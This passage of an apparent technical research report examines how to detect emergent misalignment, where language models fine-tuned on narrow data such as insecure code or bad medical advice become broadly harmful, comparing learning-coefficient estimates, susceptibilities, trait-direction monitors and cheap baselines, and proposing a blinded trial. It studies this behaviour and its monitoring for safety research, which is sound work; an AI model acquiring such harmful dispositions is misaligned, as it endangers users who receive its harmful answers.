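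The original model is far from a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, so a learning coefficient estimated with that loss will tend to start low or negative and climb as the model learns the narrow task. Fine-tuning on almost any data would produce a curve with that shape.

Measuring divergence on neutral questions avoids this. The experimenter has the checkpoint answer a fixed set of these questions, then measures how much small changes to the weights alter its next-token predictions along those answers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* uses the same kind of loss for brackets, because this loss makes every checkpoint an exact minimum.

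This loss measures how tightly the answers constrain the weights, not how harmful the answers are. In the example, the true LLC is 1/2 in all three rows because the divergence always rises quadratically in $v$. The estimate varies because it depends on the curvature. With $\tau r^2 = 100$ in the quadratic formula, it is 0.05, 0.48 and 0.41. It is highest when the model is undecided and falls again as the model becomes reliably harmful, so a firmly safe model and a firmly harmful one have similar estimates.

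Averaging over questions adds another ambiguity, because models with the same misalignment rate can have different average curvatures. A model that gives harmful answers 40% of the time on every question has an average curvature of 0.24, while one that always gives harmful answers to 40% of the questions and never to the rest has a curvature close to zero. Real answers also contain hundreds of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with harm, so a change in tone or length could easily affect the estimate more than a change in harmfulness does.

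Loss on held-out misaligned text is the only one of the three that targets the trait directly. But a safe checkpoint is far from a minimum of this loss, so the sampler moves downhill towards weights that make the harmful text more likely. With $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 100$, the estimates for the three rows are about −1.0, −0.23 and 0. The estimate rises as the model becomes misaligned, but nearly all of the rise comes from the slope of the loss. The plain loss on the same text also shows the change, falling from 6.91 to 0.05, and needs no sampling.

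It seems best to compute the LLC from the divergence on neutral questions and record the plain loss on held-out misaligned text. An experimenter could also use the misaligned text as context and measure the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions at each token. The checkpoint would then be a minimum again, and the measurement would still be closely related to harm.

### A rank-1 adapter worked by hand

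According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment occurs even when the fine-tune trains only a single rank-1 adapter. A rank-1 adapter is simple enough that its local learning coefficient (LLC) can be calculated exactly. The LLC below is calculated this way rather than measured in an experiment.

Write the adapter as $ba^\top$, where $a$ has $m$ entries and $b$ has $n$. Training starts with $a$ random and $b$ equal to zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. Take the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss, and assume that the data fix every entry of the product. For weights $a'$ and $b'$ near the checkpoint, the loss then behaves like

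$$K(a', b') = \tfrac12\lVert b'a'^\top - ba^\top\rVert^2,$$

up to constant factors that don't affect the LLC.

At the start $b = 0$, and the loss becomes $\frac12\lVert a'\rVert^2\lVert b'\rVert^2$. Since $a'$ stays close to $a$, which isn't zero, the loss rises quadratically in each of the $n$ entries of $b$. Changing $a$ has no effect while $b$ is zero, so only the entries of $b$ contribute to the LLC, which is $n/2$.

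Once $b$ is nonzero, changes to $a$ also affect the product. Only one of the $m+n$ independent ways to change the two vectors leaves the product unchanged, namely stretching one vector and shrinking the other by the same factor. The loss constrains the remaining $m+n-1$ directions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* proves that when the number of constrained directions is constant near the checkpoint, the LLC is half that number, so here it is $(m+n-1)/2$.

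For $m = n = 4$, the LLC goes from 2 to 3.5. For $m = n = 4{,}096$, it goes from 2,048 to 4,095.5, almost doubling.

This jump is unrelated to misalignment. Except in special cases, the loss has a nonzero gradient with respect to $b$ at the start, so $b$ leaves zero at the first training step whether the answers in the data are harmful, harmless or nonsense. The LLC then stays at 3.5 as long as both vectors are nonzero and the data determine the whole product. The adapter could rotate by 90° and the model could go from safe to harmful without changing the LLC.

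An estimate at finite settings would spread the jump over many steps. If $a$ has length 1, the quadratic formula gives these values for $m = n = 4$:

| Length of $b$ | Estimate at $\tau r^2 = 100$ | Estimate at $\tau r^2 = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.73 | 3.48 |
| 1 | 3.47 | 3.50 |

The estimate is halfway through its rise when the length of $b$ is about $1/\sqrt{\tau r^2}$. If $b$ grows by 0.001 per training step, this happens at step 100 with the first setting and at step 10 with the second. Either curve could be mistaken for a phase transition in the parameters, but the sampler's settings would determine the step at which it appeared.

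A matched benign run is therefore essential, since it would show the same kind of rise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* already pairs each harmful fine-tune with a benign control, though it uses them to compare behavioural scores. Subtracting one LLC curve from the other at each step may still leave a spurious difference. For example, if gradients are larger on harmful answers than on harmless ones, the harmful run's $b$ will grow faster. Comparing the runs at equal adapter length, as well as at equal steps, would help rule this out.

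### When the data leave part of the adapter free

The calculation assumed that the data fix every entry of the product. Whether they do depends on the frozen network around the adapter. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) works out this dependence by treating the network as linear near its original weights. The relevant quantity is a covariance matrix built from the adapted layer's input activations and the sensitivity of the network's output to that layer's output.

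The adapter has the same LLC as reduced-rank regression, a well-understood statistical model, if this covariance detects every low-rank change that matters. If it misses some, more settings of the adapter become indistinguishable and the LLC changes. The LLC therefore depends on this covariance as well as on the adapter's weights.

Suppose $m = n = 4$, but the layer's inputs on the neutral questions span only two of the four dimensions. Changes to $a$ in the other two dimensions then have no effect. After the first step, the LLC is $(2+4-1)/2 = 2.5$ instead of 3.5. Adding questions on new subjects could raise it to 3.5 without any change to the model.

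The same thing could happen by accident when each checkpoint is scored on its own answers, because the layer's inputs change as the answers change during the run. Scoring every checkpoint on one fixed set of texts would remove this effect, but later checkpoints might not have written those texts.

In experiments on small networks and transformers, Ferry and colleagues found that the covariance differed strongly between layers. Comparing an adapter with itself at different times is therefore safer than comparing adapters in different layers. They also found that the covariance could be degenerate overall without being degenerate along the low-rank directions an adapter uses, so an experimenter has to check those directions.

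### Adapter weights or full weights

The jump from 2 to 3.5 is an artefact of writing the change as a product of two vectors. If the experimenter instead varies all 16 entries of the $4 \times 4$ matrix that the adapter modifies, and the data determine all of them, the LLC is 8 both before and after training.

Varying every weight in the model is probably a bad idea, though. For example, rank-16 adapters on two $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrices in each of 32 layers hold about 8.4 million numbers, or 0.12% of a model with 7 billion parameters. If a sampler moved all 7 billion weights, most of them would be weights the fine-tune never touched, and the noise from all of them could hide a small change in the estimate. The sampler would also be more likely to wreck the model, as happened in Pythia-1B.

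Sampling only the adapter's own weights takes less compute and measures only how tightly the loss constrains the part of the model that fine-tuning can change, but it introduces the factorisation artefact. A reasonable compromise is to add the adapter to the original weights and then vary only the matrices it modified, which removes the artefact. In this example, those matrices contain about 1.1 billion weights, or 15% of the model, and the rest stays frozen.

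### Checkpoints that are not minima

A fine-tune of only a few hundred steps rarely reaches a minimum of its loss, and even long training doesn't guarantee one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, point out that trained language models still have small but nonzero gradients, and that there is evidence their loss has negative curvature in some directions.

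Random noise seldom reveals the directions that lower a trained model's loss. With billions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one, so adding noise nearly always raises the loss or barely changes it. SGLD finds the downhill directions because it follows the gradient, and this makes the LLC estimate too low.

Comparison with a matched benign run may not cancel this error, because the error will probably be larger in the harmful run if gradients are larger on harmful data. The error will also shrink towards the end of either run if the learning rate falls and the model settles, which would look like a late rise in complexity. Using divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss removes the error, and this is the strongest reason for choosing it.

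### The narrower safety basin along the insecure-code direction

The closest geometric evidence on emergent misalignment comes from the same study of basins. Chen and colleagues computed two directions in the weight space of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one from the gradient on insecure code and one from the gradient on secure code. They moved the weights along each direction and, at increasing distances, tested the model's safety with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and its general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

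The scores stayed flat at first along both directions and then collapsed, a shape the paper calls a basin. The safety basin was significantly narrower along the insecure-code direction than along the secure-code one, while the MMLU basins had similar widths. The paper concludes that training on insecure code can move a model out of its safety basin while it stays inside its capability basin, and offers this as an explanation of emergent misalignment.

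The result suggests that the insecure-code gradient threatens safety in particular rather than damaging the model in general. It is less convincing as an explanation of emergent misalignment, because AdvBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while emergent misalignment shows up mainly in answers to harmless questions.

The choice of model is also a concern. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only two of the 12 open models became emergently misaligned in both training runs on insecure code, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model might well lose its refusals along this direction without becoming broadly misaligned. The basin plots also follow a straight line from the original model, so they don't show when anything happens during an actual fine-tune.

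### Why the width of a basin is not the LLC

Basin width and the LLC can vary independently, so a narrower basin doesn't necessarily have a higher LLC. For example, $K = u^2$ and $K = 100u^2$ both have an LLC of 1/2, although at any tolerance the low-loss interval of the second is ten times narrower. $K = u^2$ and $K = u^2 + v^2$ have the same width along the $u$ axis, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1. The LLC depends on how quickly the low-loss volume shrinks in all directions together as the tolerance decreases, so the width along a single line can't determine it.

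A single line through weight space can also be very unrepresentative. Adding random noise to every weight left Qwen's safety score perfect up to a noise scale of 0.001, but a search for the most damaging direction found one along which every tested score collapsed at the smallest distance tried.

The scoring method creates a further difference. Each answer counted as 0 or 1, so a small enough change in the weights often changed no score. If the excess loss is exactly zero throughout a small neighbourhood, the low-loss volume there doesn't shrink as the tolerance shrinks, so the LLC is 0 whether the basin is wide or narrow. The landscape was smooth when likelihoods replaced the 0–1 scores, and an LLC computed from likelihoods would describe that smooth surface.

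*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that Fierro and Roger found in 2025 that the cosine between a fine-tune's weight update and a misalignment direction in weight space can detect emergent misalignment during training, though the evidence covers only models of about 7 billion parameters. This method comes closer than the basin plots to showing when the change happens, but it requires a known misalignment direction, which estimating the LLC does not.

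### Whether the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the training data either by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by becoming harmful in general. If the general solution is simpler, singular learning theory could explain why narrow training generalises so broadly.

Some second-hand evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues used measures of efficiency and stability in 2026 to show that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. Their account is a single sentence and doesn't define the measures. Neither measure is the LLC, but a solution that tolerates weight changes in more directions would tend to have a lower LLC.

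The free-energy formula implies that, with 6,000 training examples, an LLC lower by 10 offsets $10 \log 6{,}000 \approx 87$ units of total loss, or 0.0145 per example. If the narrow solution's LLC were higher by 10, it would have to fit the data better by at least that much for the posterior to give it more weight. This applies to the posterior, and gradient training might reach a different solution.

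If the general solution has the lower LLC on the fine-tuning loss, a model that first learned the narrow behaviour and then became broadly harmful would show a fall in the LLC, or a smaller rise than in the benign run. An experimenter looking only for upward jumps would miss this change. The rank-1 calculation doesn't rule out such a fall, because training data on one topic will probably leave many entries of the adapter's product free, so the number of free directions can differ between solutions.

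Any such pattern may be inconsistent, because Rao and colleagues found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. An LLC difference between narrow and general solutions might also reflect answer length or format. To check, an experimenter could train both solutions on answers with the same length and format, then compare their LLCs at equal fine-tuning loss.

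## Finding a change when the trait direction is not known in advance

Tracking a trait direction works only if the researcher already suspects which trait is changing, but a fine-tune can also change a model in ways nobody thought to check. The LLC and susceptibilities don't require a trait direction, though both require other choices and much more compute.

| | Trait direction | LLC curve | Susceptibilities |
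|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to make beforehand | Trait, contrasting prompts, layer, neutral questions | Loss, texts, weights to vary, sampler settings | As for the LLC, plus an observable and the texts to perturb towards |
| What a change in the reading shows | Activations moved along the direction | The loss constrains the weights more tightly, or less, than before | Some components respond differently to some texts |
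| Does it name the trait? | Yes, though related traits overlap | No | Partly, by pointing to a kind of text |
| Typical false alarms | Harmless drift, especially in long runs | Falling loss, a growing adapter, a checkpoint settling into a minimum | Differences in length or style, reorganisation that leaves behaviour unchanged |
| Computing time per checkpoint | About a second | 23 minutes to 15 hours | 23 minutes for all adapters together, 12 hours for 32 layers separately, plus loss evaluations |

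The times are for a 7-billion-parameter model on the processor assumed earlier, and the times for susceptibilities assume the shorter chains.

Both sampling methods take more compute than questioning the model. Nghiem and colleagues sampled 72 answers per checkpoint, each at most 600 tokens, for a total of up to 43,200 tokens. Generating them with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about $6 \times 10^{14}$ operations, while 800 sampling steps take about 900 times as many. The gap narrows because the judge adds 144 calls and generation uses a processor less efficiently than training does, but it is still large. The only good reason to use the LLC or susceptibilities is that they might detect something the questions miss.

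### How much the researcher has to know

A whole-model LLC computed on the fine-tuning loss requires the least prior knowledge, because the researcher already has the training data. It is also the most likely to miss broad misalignment, which may barely affect that loss. A refined LLC or a susceptibility can be more sensitive, but the researcher has to choose a component, a set of texts, or both.

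The largest application of susceptibilities so far relied heavily on knowing in advance what was wrong with the model. *Patterning in Practice* set out to correct a reward model that favoured long and heavily formatted answers, and its observables were losses on a benchmark built to separate style from correctness. Retraining on reweighted data raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

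The same retraining also unintentionally lowered accuracy on safety questions that a model should answer, by 44.1 points on the comparisons where style favoured the better answer. The team saw this fall on the benchmark and guessed that it came from training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. They found 2,112 such pairs, and an ablation confirmed that these largely explained the fall. The susceptibilities helped the team trace the problem to the data, but only after an ordinary behavioural test had found it.

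Susceptibilities can also reveal a group that nobody was looking for. In the same dataset, 2,504 pairs had the same susceptibility profile because the software had cut the texts off before the two answers began to differ. A simple search for duplicates would also have found this group.

Gordon and colleagues came closer to working without a hypothesis, since they found their clusters first and interpreted them afterwards. They still had to choose the kinds of text, and a pattern absent from the chosen texts can't form a cluster. A broad collection of texts is a reasonable substitute for knowing the trait. It should include harmful answers on many subjects and in several formats, because a collection of ordinary prose and code might show no change.

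It is still an open question whether the LLC is the right general measure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks in a research agenda which large-scale variables distinguish the phases of training. It names the training loss and the LLC as candidates suggested by singular learning theory.

### Why small changes are harder to detect

Murfet expects transitions to come in a range of sizes. The largest, such as the onset of in-context learning, change how the whole network computes, and he expects researchers to find these first. Smaller ones should require more compute and better methods, much as physicists need higher energies to study matter at shorter distances. He sees this as an advantage because small transitions are then unlikely to obscure the large ones. But he also says the programme could fail if the transitions that matter for alignment are all too small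 to detect with a reasonable amount of compute.

Emergent misalignment could well be one of the small changes, since alignment reportedly made up very little of the total shift in behaviour that Arnold and Lörch measured.

The volume law gives a rough idea of how the difficulty grows with the size of the network. If $K$ is the excess loss of one draw from the localized posterior, then $n\beta K$ follows a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal $\lambda$. The average of $N$ independent draws therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{\lambda/N}$. To detect a rise from $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_2$ at three standard errors, each of the two checkpoints needs about

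$$N = \frac{9(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)^2}$$

independent draws.

Suppose the misaligned disposition constrains ten new directions, which adds 5 to the LLC. In a component with an LLC of 20, about 16 draws are enough to detect this rise. In a rank-1 adapter with an LLC of about 4,095 (the value calculated earlier for a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix), detecting the same rise takes about 2,950 draws. If 800 SGLD steps are equivalent to only 50 independent draws, this would take 47,200 steps per checkpoint.

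This calculation covers only sampling noise. If the LLC also varies by 5 between checkpoints in benign runs, extra draws will not help, and the researcher needs such runs to measure the normal variation.

Measuring components separately makes a small change easier to detect but also makes false alarms more likely. For example, 64 adapters and 40 checkpoints give about 2,500 comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints. If the noise is normally distributed, three or four of these will show a rise of more than three standard errors by chance. Susceptibilities are measured separately for each kind of text, which multiplies the number of comparisons further.

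### Cheaper measures that use no trait directions

Any new measure should have to beat quantities that take almost no compute. Nghiem and colleagues compared several of these with their seven-trait monitor on the same 468 checkpoints:

- **Principal components.** They took the average shift in activations at each checkpoint and projected it onto the seven directions along which the calibration runs varied most.
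- **Sparse-autoencoder features.** They trained an autoencoder with 256 features on the original model's activations, then measured how far each feature's value had shifted.
- **Adapter norm.** They took the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$, either for the whole adapter or layer by layer.
- **Random directions, activation shift and training loss.** They projected the activation shift onto seven random directions, measured its total length, and used the training loss at the same step.

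| Measurement | Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Adapter norm, by layer | Linear | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven principal components | Linear | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of activation shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Autoencoder features | Linear | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
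| Seven random directions | Random forest | 43.9% | – | – |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Adapter norm, total | Random forest | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher predicted misalignment rate than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

The length of the activation shift is the most instructive alternative. This single number ranks checkpoints about as well as the seven principal components do, without using any direction. Many of its misses come from the alarm threshold. LLaMA's runs on subtle misinformation account for 27 of the 52 dangerous checkpoints it missed. LLaMA's activations had shifted just as far on insecure code without the model becoming dangerous, so the forest had probably learned that a large shift is safe in this model.

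That AUROC of 0.959 probably overstates how well the measure works. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 come from the runs on number sequences, which barely moved the activations. Some of the matched benign runs on sports stories moved them much further, so the length of the activation shift would probably have separated those runs less well from the dangerous ones.

None of these measures uses trait directions, but all depend on labels, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted every regressor to the labelled calibration runs. Comparing these results with a raw LLC curve would therefore put the LLC at an unfair disadvantage. A fair test would either fit the same regressors to LLC estimates or withhold the labels from every method.

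The results also depend heavily on the regressor. With the seven principal components as input, switching to a random forest raised the share of dangerous checkpoints missed from 18.0% to 58.5%. The autoencoder result is only weak evidence against autoencoders in general, because this one was tiny and trained in a few seconds.

In a second study, the size of a weight update was again a poor sign of harm. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests, and trained others on refusals or ordinary tasks. The norm of the update separated harmful from harmless fine-tunes with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74, depending on the test, and a score based on the update's spectrum reached 0.63 to 0.68.

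They did much better with reference fine-tunes whose purpose they knew. They averaged the weight updates from harmful fine-tunes to get $\mu_C$ and from harmless ones to get $\mu_N$, then fitted an unknown update as

$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N,$$

with neither coefficient allowed to be negative. The score is essentially $\gamma_C/(\gamma_C + \gamma_N)$, so coefficients of 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.25. Its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, and four to eight reference runs of each kind were enough to come close to the full set.

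Most of the difference here came from knowing what to look for, as it did with the trait-space monitor. But Bao and colleagues compared separately fine-tuned models, so their results do not show when a change occurs within one run. They also trained the models directly to comply with harmful requests, which is a different problem from misalignment that spreads from a narrow dataset.

### Finding out what changed

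A general measure is most useful for flagging a stretch of training, such as steps 60 to 80, so that the researcher can then compare the models at either end.

One way to compare them without a hypothesis is to look at the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original into rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. For two checkpoints of the same run, this would be

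$$W_{80} - W_{60} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in the layer's output. The researcher runs many different texts through the later model and reads the ones whose activations align most closely with $u_1$, then $u_2$, and so on. If those texts are mostly reckless advice, the researcher has a hypothesis to test.

Zhong and Raghunathan report that the largest pieces correspond to newly acquired behaviours. In publicly released OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, they found a focus on mathematical problem-solving, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Applying the method to neighbouring checkpoints would extend their work, and should be easiest with a rank-1 adapter, because the difference between two checkpoints then contains at most two pieces.

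The method seems more useful for suggesting what changed than for detecting whether the change is harmful. When Bao and colleagues adapted it to score fine-tunes for harm, its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.66, although they applied it to just two of the matrices in each attention layer.

Once there is a hypothesis, scoring fixed pairs of answers can test it more sensitively than sampling answers. Haseeb and Tahir measured how much fine-tuning had increased a model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one to the same question. If $S$ is the log-likelihood of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one, the shift at checkpoint $k$ is $\Delta S_k = S_k - S_0$. Suppose $S$ starts at $-2.0$ and rises to $-1.6$. The model still prefers the aligned answer and might never give the misaligned one in a small sample, but $\Delta S$ is already $0.4$.

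In their models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, the average shift on ten held-out pairs was 0.29 to 0.30, and nine of the ten pairs shifted towards the misaligned answer in each model. They compared only finished fine-tunes with the original, so it is unknown how early the shift appears. The medical model wrote the answers, so the test can miss misalignment expressed in a very different style.

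The second step ends with sampling answers to new questions at the checkpoints on either side of the flagged stretch. At 1,600 answers per checkpoint, testing all 200 checkpoints in the run would take 320,000 answers, while testing only ten flagged checkpoints would take 16,000.

If the researcher already knows which behaviour to test, however, a binary search finds the onset with even less compute. The researcher tests the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the onset, and repeats. This finds the onset among 200 checkpoints in eight tests, or 12,800 answers, provided that the misalignment rate crosses the threshold only once. A general measure is therefore worth computing mainly when nobody knows which behaviour to test, or when the disposition forms before it affects the answers.

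### A trial that could decide between the methods

No experiment has compared these methods under equal conditions. A trial could use short fine-tunes of about 125 steps, similar to those of Nghiem and colleagues.

Each dangerous run needs a matched benign run with the same questions, training order and random seed. Bao and colleagues used such pairs, changing only the answers to harmful requests from compliance to refusal. The answers should also have equal lengths, because length greatly distorted the early results of Rao and colleagues. The organisers must also test the benign runs for misalignment, because harmless data do not guarantee a safe run. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on school mathematics, nine checkpoints exceeded the 6% threshold.

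Runs in which harmful data does not cause misalignment would be a useful second control. Nghiem and colleagues found that Qwen's final misalignment rate was 0% with rank-4 adapters and 23% with rank-128 adapters trained on the same kinds of data, though with only one seed per dataset. A measure that changes equally at both ranks is probably detecting the harmful data rather than a misaligned disposition. Adapter rank also affects the LLC, so each rank would need its own benign runs for comparison.

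The organisers would choose each run's trait from a list of ten and hide the choice from the analyst. The list would include broad misalignment and traits such as flattery or an unusual writing style. The analyst would receive the checkpoints, a fixed set of neutral questions and a broad collection of texts, but no training data, and would therefore have to estimate the LLC using divergence on the neutral questions as the loss. The direction tracker would use the usual seven traits, some of which would be irrelevant.

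To bound the date when the disposition forms, the organisers would start half the dangerous runs on harmless data and switch them to harmful data at a random step. The disposition could form no earlier than the switch and no later than behavioural onset. The matched benign run would switch to different harmless data at the same step, because any change of data can disturb these measures.

**Saving enough checkpoints.** Some models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* became misaligned within the first few steps of training on medical advice. It would therefore be sensible to save a checkpoint at every step up to step 40 and at every fifth step after that, which gives 57 checkpoints. With the rank-16 adapters described earlier, these would take up less than a gigabyte per run.

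**Fixing the detection rule.** The same rule should apply to every measure, and the organisers should set its threshold using benign runs alone. One suitable rule is a cumulative sum. Let $z_k$ be the change in a measure since the previous checkpoint, minus the average change in the benign runs and divided by their standard deviation. Starting from zero, compute

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - 0.5),$$

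and raise the alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $h$. If the values of $z_k$ are 0.2, 0.1, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.8, the sums are 0, 0, 1.0, 2.5 and 3.8. With $h = 3$, the alarm comes at the fifth checkpoint, and the rule dates the start of the change to the third, where the sum first left zero. A second sum with the sign of $z_k$ reversed would catch falls, which matter because the LLC can drop during a harmful change. For measures with many components, the rule would use the largest sum, with $h$ raised until it rarely gives an alarm in benign runs.

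**Using enough seeds.** If a method raises no alarm in $n$ independent benign runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is roughly $3/n$. Nghiem and colleagues had no false alarms in 12 safe runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate per run as high as 22%. Sixty benign runs without a false alarm would lower the limit to about 5%. With 60 dangerous runs added, and 20 more benign runs to set the thresholds, sampling for 23 minutes at every checkpoint would take about 3,100 processor-hours. That is a lot of computation but feasible, whereas running the 15-hour chains would probably not be.

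The trial would score each method by the share of dangerous runs it missed, the share of benign runs in which it raised a false alarm, and the number of steps between its estimated date and the interval in which the disposition could have formed. A useful method has to beat guessing. If changes are equally likely at any step of a 125-step run, always guessing the middle gives an average error of about 31 steps. The analyst would also write down what had changed before learning the answer, and someone else would match that description to the list of ten traits. A random match would be correct 10% of the time.

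The onset can shift between seeds, as it did for Qwen3-235B, and this would provide a particularly good test of a measure. The measure is probably related to the disposition if the date it gives moves with the onset from seed to seed, but if that date stays the same, the measure is more likely to reflect the training schedule or the growth of the adapter.

| Method | Results in its favour | Results against it |
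|---|---|---|
| Trait directions | Dates the listed traits accurately and also detects traits outside the list | Stays flat for unlisted traits or unfamiliar formats, or gives alarms in benign runs |
| LLC curve | Dates changes better than the loss, adapter norm and activation shift do | Changes equally in benign runs, or adds nothing to those cheaper measures |
| Susceptibilities | Show a response to harmful texts outside the training topic and lead the analyst to the right trait | Work only when someone has chosen texts for the trait in advance |
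| Cheap measures | Match the sampling methods on timing and false alarms | Miss changes that the sampling methods reliably find |

Accurate dates would also be more valuable if they preceded behavioural onset. An LLC change that appeared 20 steps before the first harmful answers, and in no benign run, would be strong evidence that the measure detects something that questioning the model misses. A change at the same step as the first harmful answers would still help when the trait is unknown, but a developer who knew which questions to ask would have no reason to run the sampling.

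The methods might also find no sharp change, even in runs that clearly end in misalignment. If $\Delta S$ and the misalignment rate also rose slowly in those runs, the disposition most likely formed gradually, which would be evidence against a phase transition more than against the measures. If $\Delta S$ jumped within a few steps while the LLC and susceptibilities stayed flat, those two measures would have failed.
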